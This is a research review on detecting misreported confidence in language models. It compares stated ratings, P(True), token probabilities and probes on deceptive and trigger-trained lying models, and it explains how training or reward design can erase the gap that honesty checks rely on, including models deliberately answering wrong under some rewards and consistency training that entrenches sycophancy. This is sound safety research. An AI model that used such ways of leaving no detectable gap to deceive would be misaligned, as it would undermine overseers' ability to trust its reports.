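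In the original DeceptionBench conversations, GPT-OSS rated its deceptive answers at 0.78 and its other answers at 0.76. In a new conversation, it rated the deceptive answers at 0.56 and the others at 0.75. One would expect this drop for the deceptive answers if the scenario had inflated their original rating. But the result rests on only 23 deceptive answers, and the model might have rated them higher the first time because it could see its own reasoning. Asad and colleagues couldn't get a usable P(True) from this model, so its ratings can't be compared with its internal confidence.

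This method needs only text access, which makes it a practical first step with closed models. But it compares one stated number with another, so a model that exaggerated its confidence in both conversations would pass.

#### Stated belief, P(True) and token probabilities

Asad and colleagues also compared how well different scores separated deceptive from other answers. These are the AUROC values without any request for falsehood:

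| Model and benchmark | Stated belief | Stated commitment | P(True) | Token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 0.884 | 0.732 | 0.710 | 0.603 |
| Qwen, MASK | 0.864 | 0.723 | 0.856 | 0.608 |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | 0.716 | 0.558 | 0.643 | 0.522 |
| GLM, MASK | 0.825 | 0.649 | 0.642 | 0.737 |

The best of these is the basis for their headline score of 0.89 for unprompted deception. Their other headline score, 0.99 for instructed deception, is much less informative. It pools answers from all the instructions, and on the ethical dilemmas the models almost never deceived unless instructed to. A method could therefore score well there just by detecting which instruction the model had received.

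Stated belief beat both internal measures in every row, but these models were deceptive about facts and mostly candid about their confidence. If a model gives a false answer and then rates it as probably false, its stated confidence is honest, and a check of that confidence should find nothing wrong. The high scores depend on this candour, so they don't show whether checking reports against internal readings would help if a model had a reason to misreport the belief rating itself.

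The internal measures also had problems. Token confidence here was the average over the whole reply, including the reasoning and the ratings, so it is a poor measure of confidence in the answer. P(True) worked reasonably well for Qwen but not for GLM. In new conversations about DeceptionBench, GLM's P(True) was 0.89 for deceptive answers and 0.93 for the others, while its stated belief was 0.56 and 0.81. Asad and colleagues consider GLM's P(True) unreliable. A researcher who trusted it would find a gap of −0.33 on the deceptive answers and conclude that GLM was understating its confidence in them.

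They also trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen and GPT-OSS while each model judged whether a response was deceptive. These probes reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 when given only the answer. When the researchers applied the same probes to hidden states from when the models wrote the deceptive answers, the probes did no better than random directions could. So a probe that detects deception while a model is judging a response may not work while the model is writing a deceptive one.

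### Models trained to give false answers

Prompted lies may be unusually easy to detect, because the instruction to lie is in the model's context. Asad and colleagues therefore tested models that researchers on an earlier project had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the user's message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name or a morning timestamp. Six combinations of model and trigger worked well enough to use, producing 877 false answers.

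In four combinations, average belief in the false answers was between 0.45 and 0.60. In the other two, it was 0.84 (Gemma 3 27B) and 0.87 (Qwen2.5 72B). For that Qwen model, none of the three measures separated false answers from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 for stated belief, 0.50 for commitment and 0.45 for token confidence.

Token confidence did better for Gemma with the timestamp trigger, where it separated false from true answers with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.81 for stated belief. But the false answers came from messages with the trigger and the true ones from messages without it, so token confidence may have reflected the trigger's effect on the model's writing rather than doubt about the answer.

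The two models with high belief may not have been misreporting anything. Asad and colleagues think the models behave as though they believe the false answers, in which case the high numbers reflect real belief. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, argue that this is a general problem with trained liars. A model that has learned to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be contradicting.

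Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models whose beliefs are visible in their written reasoning. One reasons that the user is female and uses feminine word endings when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing scores 0.5. On prompted lies, their two probes and a classifier based on token probabilities had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained models, these medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected the trained models for having readable beliefs.

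*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports better results for probes. Across eight models trained to lie, four kinds of probe had median AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.91. The researchers trained the probes on hidden states from the lying models and applied them after asking the model whether it had responded truthfully. This probably helped, but it requires labelled examples of the model's lies and honest answers. All four probes did worst, at 0.60 to 0.64, on a model trained to underperform at mathematics. This may be the closest of the eight cases to misreported confidence, because the deception concerns the model's own ability.

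### What a flag is worth

Even a fairly accurate check produces mostly false alarms if misreports are rare. Suppose a model misreports its confidence in 20 of 1,000 answers, and the check flags 80% of the misreports and 10% of the sincere answers. The check then flags 16 misreports and 98 sincere answers, so only 16 of its 114 flags (14%) are correct.

In general, if π is the share of answers with a misreport, t is the catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate:

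share of flags that are right = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

| Misreports | Catch rate | False alarms | Flags per 1,000 answers | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 10% | 114 | 14% |
| 2% | 80% | 1% | 26 | 62% |
| 2% | 73.2% | 1% | 24 | 60% |
| 56% | 80% | 10% | 492 | 91% |

The 73.2% comes from Cooney and colleagues. An earlier project had reported that a probe caught at least 96% of prompted lies with a 1% false-alarm rate, but Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold. When they corrected it, the catch rate fell to 73.2%. That figure is optimistic here because the probe detected prompted lies about facts, and there is no comparable figure for misreported confidence.

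Cutting false alarms from 10% to 1% improves the check far more than catching the last few misreports. Even if the check in the first row caught every misreport, only 17% of its flags would be correct. The main obstacle is therefore that gaps between internal and stated confidence can have causes other than dishonesty, and the paired design is valuable mostly because it removes some of those causes.

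Testing the flagged answers again would also help. If the second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, 57% of the answers flagged twice would be misreports. The actual share would probably be lower, because the two tests would tend to make the same mistakes. For example, a question with many right answers lowers sampling agreement every time, so a sincere answer to it would keep getting flagged. The second test should therefore use a different measure of internal confidence or a different response format.

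Counting flags instead of judging each answer doesn't solve the problem either. With no misreports, the check in the first row would flag about 100 of 1,000 answers, give or take 9 or 10 by chance. With 2% misreports, it would flag about 114, which is hard to distinguish from chance variation in an honest model. The check works much better when misreporting is common. In the last row, which uses the rate at which GPT-OSS-120B exaggerated on hard tasks in the delegation game, nine in ten flags would be right.

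### The experiment that is missing

Researchers don't seem to have published an experiment that makes a model misreport its confidence and then scores token confidence, a probe and the stated number together. The closest studies each cover part of such an experiment.

| Study | What the model misreports | What the researchers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Arghal and colleagues | Its chance of success | Stated confidence with a supplied probability, or with a plain report |
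| Asad and colleagues | Facts | Two stated ratings, P(True), token confidence |
| Cooney and colleagues | Facts and its own hidden behaviour | Probes, token probabilities, written reasoning |

Existing methods would be enough to run it:

1. Choose questions with a single right answer on which the model's internal readings and plain stated confidence are both in the middle of the scale.

2. Plant the misreport. One way is to offer a payment for high confidence after the model has answered. Another is to adapt the training method of Cooney and colleagues, who describe the hidden behaviour in a prompt, collect the model's replies, and then train it on those replies without the prompt. A model could learn in this way to add 0.3 to its confidence in medical answers only.

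3. Verify that the model still has the lower estimate, for instance because it appears in the written reasoning or governs whether the model looks an answer up. The readings under test shouldn't have access to this evidence.

4. Train a second model that becomes sincerely more confident in the same answers, and acts accordingly.

5. Compute D for each reading, and report the catch rate for the first model at a fixed false-alarm rate for the second.

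The sincerely confident model is important because both models would state higher confidence than before, so a test that looked only at stated confidence would flag them equally. If the internal readings rise in the sincere model and stay low in the misreporting one, they can distinguish the two models when stated confidence can't. The researchers should also test two versions of the probe, one trained before they planted the misreport and one trained afterwards, since someone checking a real model wouldn't have labelled examples of its misreports.

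The third step limits what the experiment could prove. Cooney and colleagues point out that showing what a model really believes is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build test cases in which some method can find the hidden belief. Passing the test would therefore show only that the check works on misreports of that kind.

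## How a misreport can leave no gap

A misreport shows up fully in the gap only if the internal reading doesn't change. If training adds 0.4 to the confidence a model states but also adds 0.3 to the internal reading, the gap grows by only 0.1. If training adds 0.4 to both, the gap doesn't grow.

The paired test doesn't solve this. A shift that training built into the model is present with and without a motive to exaggerate, so it cancels out when the two cases are compared.

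### Training that moves both numbers

The clearest demonstration comes from image and tabular classifiers, not language models. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender's model makes no decision when its confidence is low, so the lender lowers the model's confidence on those applicants and sends them through a burdensome review.

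An institution can do this without making the model less accurate. In one test, the targets were people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan. The model's accuracy on this group was 93.6% before the change and 93.7% after. In another test, the researchers made an image classifier unsure only about willow trees, and it still classified 92% of them correctly.

The confidence these models report is their internal probability, so the gap is zero by definition. Rabanser and colleagues also use a cryptographic proof that the reported numbers came from the deployed model. This proof alone would not expose the tampering, because the altered model does compute those numbers.

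Checking calibration does expose the tampering, because the model is right much more often than its lowered confidence implies. In the confidence range that the tampering targeted, the calibration error was 0.58 for the image classifier and 0.11 for the loan model. But this test needs a labelled reference set that includes enough of the affected cases. As the researchers removed those cases, the tampering became harder to detect. Miscalibration can also occur without tampering, so they treat a high calibration error as a reason to investigate further.

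A language model in this position would be misreporting only if it still had a different estimate internally. If its hidden states still supported the old estimate, a probe might find it. If they didn't, the model would sincerely be less confident, and the lender would be the dishonest one. The same doubt applies to the two models in Asad and colleagues' tests that rated the false answers they had been trained to give as probably true.

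Two inflated numbers can also roughly agree without any tampering. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the reasoning model Qwen3-14B on three sets of factual questions, and it answered 26% correctly on average. The calibration error was 0.54 for stated confidence and 0.70 for token confidence. If both numbers were too high throughout, stated confidence averaged about 0.80 and token confidence about 0.95. The gap would then be about −0.15, and a researcher who relied on token confidence might conclude that the model understated its confidence. A correctness probe, whose calibration error averaged 0.06 on the same questions, would have shown a gap of roughly +0.5.

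### Training the report to match a reading

Developers can also close the gap on purpose, by training a model to state what an internal reading shows. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), for example, fine-tunes models to express their own uncertainty and builds on Yona and colleagues' measure of faithfulness. This kind of training may well make reports more useful. But a trained report can match the internal reading even when the reading is wrong, so agreement between them mostly shows that the training worked.

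How much evidence this destroys depends on the training target, and methods that sound similar use different ones.

#### EliCal

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* proposes a two-stage method called EliCal. In the first stage, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each of about 560,000 questions and trained the model to predict how many agreed with its main answer, which requires no answer key. In the second stage, they trained it on 1,000 labelled questions to predict the share of its answers that were right. The resulting model performed about 98% as well as one trained on correctness labels for all 560,000 questions. It also did better on an unfamiliar set of exam questions than a model trained only on correctness labels.

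EliCal gets its confidence from an added linear layer that reads the hidden state at the end of the question and outputs a number, so this confidence is closer to a probe's output than to something the model states in words. After the first stage, comparing this number with sampling agreement would test how well the layer had learned its target, not whether the model was honest.

#### ConfTuner

ConfTuner trains the stated number itself, and its target is correctness. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, take the probability qᵢ that the model gives to each confidence i on a scale from 0 to N, and compute this loss:

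ℓ = Σᵢ qᵢ (y − i/N)²

Here y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the true chance of being right is η, the expected loss from stating i/N is (i/N − η)² + η(1 − η). The second term doesn't depend on what the model states, so the model minimizes its expected loss by putting all its probability on the value of i/N closest to η.

They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on one question set, then tested them on that set and four others. Average calibration error fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral 8B, but only from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5 7B.

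The loss doesn't include sampling agreement or the answer's token confidence, so if the stated number matched either one, that would still be some evidence that it reflects the model's own estimate. A match with a correctness probe would be weaker evidence, because the probe and the report would both have been trained on answer keys, and both could reflect which topics the model is bad at.

#### The Gemma 3 4B study

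The confidence target in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* also needs an answer key, although the title suggests that it uses agreement between samples. The author, Cacioli, sampled ten answers to each trivia question, counted the right ones, and converted the count to a confidence between 5% (none right) and 95% (all right).

The preregistered plan was to train Gemma 3 4B only on questions where its most common answer was right. This left 1,107 of 2,000 questions, and most of them had a target confidence of 95%, so the model learned to state high confidence in nearly everything. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%.

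Cacioli then did an unplanned training run on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.501 for a control model trained on shuffled targets. The trained model stated either 5% or 95% on almost every question. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5%, and 77% of the time when it stated 95%. Accuracy fell again, to 49.7%, so the training changed the answers as well as the reports. Some of the improvement may have come from answers that were easier to classify.

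This target can also move a model's stated confidence away from its internal confidence. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, sampling agreement is 1 but the target is 0.05. If training succeeded on that question and the model kept giving the same answer, the gap would be −0.95. The stated number would be much better for users, but an honesty check based on sampling agreement would flag it.

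#### Training towards a probe

Other methods use a probe's output as the target. Cacioli (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, found that linear probes separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88 in seven of eight models, while stated confidence averaged about 95% to 99%. The paper's method uses a probe to generate the confidence that the model learns to state. Xi and colleagues developed a similar method for reasoning models:

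1. Train a linear probe on labelled trivia questions to predict whether an answer is right, using the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer.
2. Have the model answer each training question 20 times, and score the responses with the probe.
3. Replace the confidence stated in each response with the probe's score, including any number in the reasoning.
4. Have another model select responses whose wording fits the new number.
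5. Train the base version of the model on the selected responses.

In one response, Qwen3-14B named York as the first British European City of Culture and stated 85% confidence. The right answer was Glasgow. The probe scored the model's answer at 0.665, so the researchers changed the stated confidence from 85% to 66% and left the rest of the text unchanged.

On the three question sets outside the training data, this reduced calibration error from 0.542 to 0.113. Using the average probe score for each question reduced it further, to 0.099. Training on the model's actual success rate for each question reduced it only to 0.227, although that rate was a more accurate label. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to reproduce the probe's ranking because it comes from the model's own hidden states, while the actual success rate also varies in ways they don't reflect. If so, the trained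 model's reports draw on internal information.

The experiment also shows that a small gap can be poor evidence of honesty. On the quarter of answers where the original model's stated confidence most exceeded the probe's, the trained model's stated confidence differed from the probe's by 0.16 on average. For a model trained the same way but on the original stated numbers, the difference was 0.59. The honesty check would rate the model with the smaller gap as much more honest, although the two differed only in the numbers the researchers put in their training data. Miao and Ungar's steering also closes the gap, without retraining, by making a model state a number derived from a probe.

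| Method | Training target | Answer key needed? |
|---|---|---|
| EliCal, first stage | Sampling agreement | No |
| EliCal, second stage | Share of answers that are right | Yes |
| ConfTuner | Whether the answer is right | Yes |
| Gemma 3 4B study | Number of right answers out of ten | Yes |
| Xi and colleagues | Output of a correctness probe | Yes, to train the probe |

A gap that appears after such training could still be informative. If a model's stated confidence normally matches the probe's reading but is much higher when the model has something to gain, the gap has fewer innocent explanations than it would in a model without that training. Researchers don't seem to have tested this.

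### Rewards that make giving up pay

Training can also make stated confidence accurate by making the answers worse. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out responses, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Suppose the reward depends on correctness and on the stated confidence c:

- Right answer: 1 − k(1 − c)²
- Wrong answer: −kc²

A model with a chance p of being right does best to state c = p, which earns p − kp(1 − p) on average. But it could also give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which earns 0. If k = 1, an honest attempt earns p², so trying is always better. If k = 2, an honest attempt earns p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half, so the model earns more by deliberately answering hard questions wrong.

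Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found that this happens in practice. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on questions about a set of source texts, some of which they had removed. Its accuracy depended on the reward:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
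| k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

With k = 2, accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but hardly changed on another. Models that had learned to give up would sometimes answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

That report is sincere about the answer the model gave. P(True) or a correctness probe would presumably rate "Unknown" near zero too, so there would be no gap, even though the model has hidden that it could have given a better answer. Tan and colleagues took no internal readings, so this remains a prediction.

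They also found that a purely logarithmic score, with no separate reward for being right, reduced accuracy to nearly zero on every dataset. But models don't always exploit such rewards. *Rewarding Doubt* uses a reward based on the logarithmic score, and when Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested its method on Llama 3 8B in *From Sampling to Cognition*, accuracy fell only from 69.8% to 68.8%.

### Errors that every reading shares

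The gap can also be zero because the model is sincerely wrong. Li, He and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B each trivia question ten times and found cases they call "stably wrong", where it kept giving the same false answer. Sampling agreement is then 1, so there is no gap if the model states 100% confidence.

Adding more measures of confidence may not reveal the error. Xi and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, all their measures stayed between 0.65 and 0.89. Even the probe, which was trained on correctness labels, gave 0.67.

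Li, He and colleagues use an answer key to address stable errors. They train the model to state 25% confidence if all ten sampled answers are the same wrong one, and 0% if they are ten different wrong ones. Their method cut average calibration error from 25.4% to 6.4%. But when a model repeats a falsehood every time and states 25%, it is reporting a figure it learned from training with the answer key, even though its repeated answers suggest higher confidence.

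Some training methods may make shared errors more stable. Consistency training trains a model to give consistent answers across repeated samples or different versions of a prompt, usually without an answer key. One version samples three responses, selects the one with the highest average token log-probability, a measure of the model's token confidence, and trains the model on it.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven such methods to models they had first trained to have particular faults. One fault was sycophancy, here defined as confirming users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. It decreased in only 25% of 174 runs, and in only 15% of runs with the token-probability method. Reward hacking, or exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored, decreased in 63% of 175 runs.

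They think the difference arose partly because the sycophantic replies followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while the reward hacking took many forms. Selecting among responses also seems to matter, because training on a single unselected response per prompt did not increase sycophancy. Among Llama models, consistency training increased sycophancy by about 20 percentage points in base models but had almost no net effect in instruction-tuned ones, so assistants may be less vulnerable.

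Africa and Mani did not measure confidence. But if a model endorses a user's wrong answer in every sample, its sampling agreement will be high. If it also states high confidence, the check will show no gap. Consistency training could make that pattern more common.

### Keeping one reading out of training

Developers can address this by keeping at least one internal reading out of training and using it only for checking. For example, if they train stated confidence towards sampling agreement, they could check the result with a probe. They would also have to avoid using the probe to choose between versions of the model, because repeatedly picking the version with the smallest gap is a slower way of training on the probe.

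Xi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with ConfTuner, which adjusts only the final stated confidence. About 22% of the trained model's responses also gave a confidence level during the reasoning. In 28% of those, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points, compared with 0.5% for the original model. The gap showed that training had changed the final number, but it wasn't a sign that the model was misleading users. The final number had become much better calibrated, with an error of 0.125 instead of 0.542 on unfamiliar question sets. After training with the researchers' own method, which rewrites both numbers, only 0.1% of such responses had a gap that large.

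A reading kept out of training can also fail to be independent of the one used in training. A second probe trained on the same hidden states and labels would probably repeat the first one's mistakes. Sampling agreement would be a better check on a model trained towards a probe, though it can still share errors with the probe.

Training may also change the hidden states so much that an old probe stops working. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training Llama 3 8B against a probe for harmful text while repeatedly updating the probe. In one example, a probe fitted from scratch to the trained model still responded to the word "bomb". This suggests that the training had not erased the information, but the example concerns harmful content, not confidence. Refitting a correctness probe would also require new labelled answers from the trained model.

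A held-out reading will also match the stated number if training has moved every reading or if the model is sincerely mistaken. Only questions with known answers can reveal the error, and they have to cover the subject where it occurs, as with the lender's model.

Outsiders also don't know which readings a developer has used. If the developer of a text-only model has trained its stated confidence to match sampling agreement, an outsider may have no independent reading left to check.
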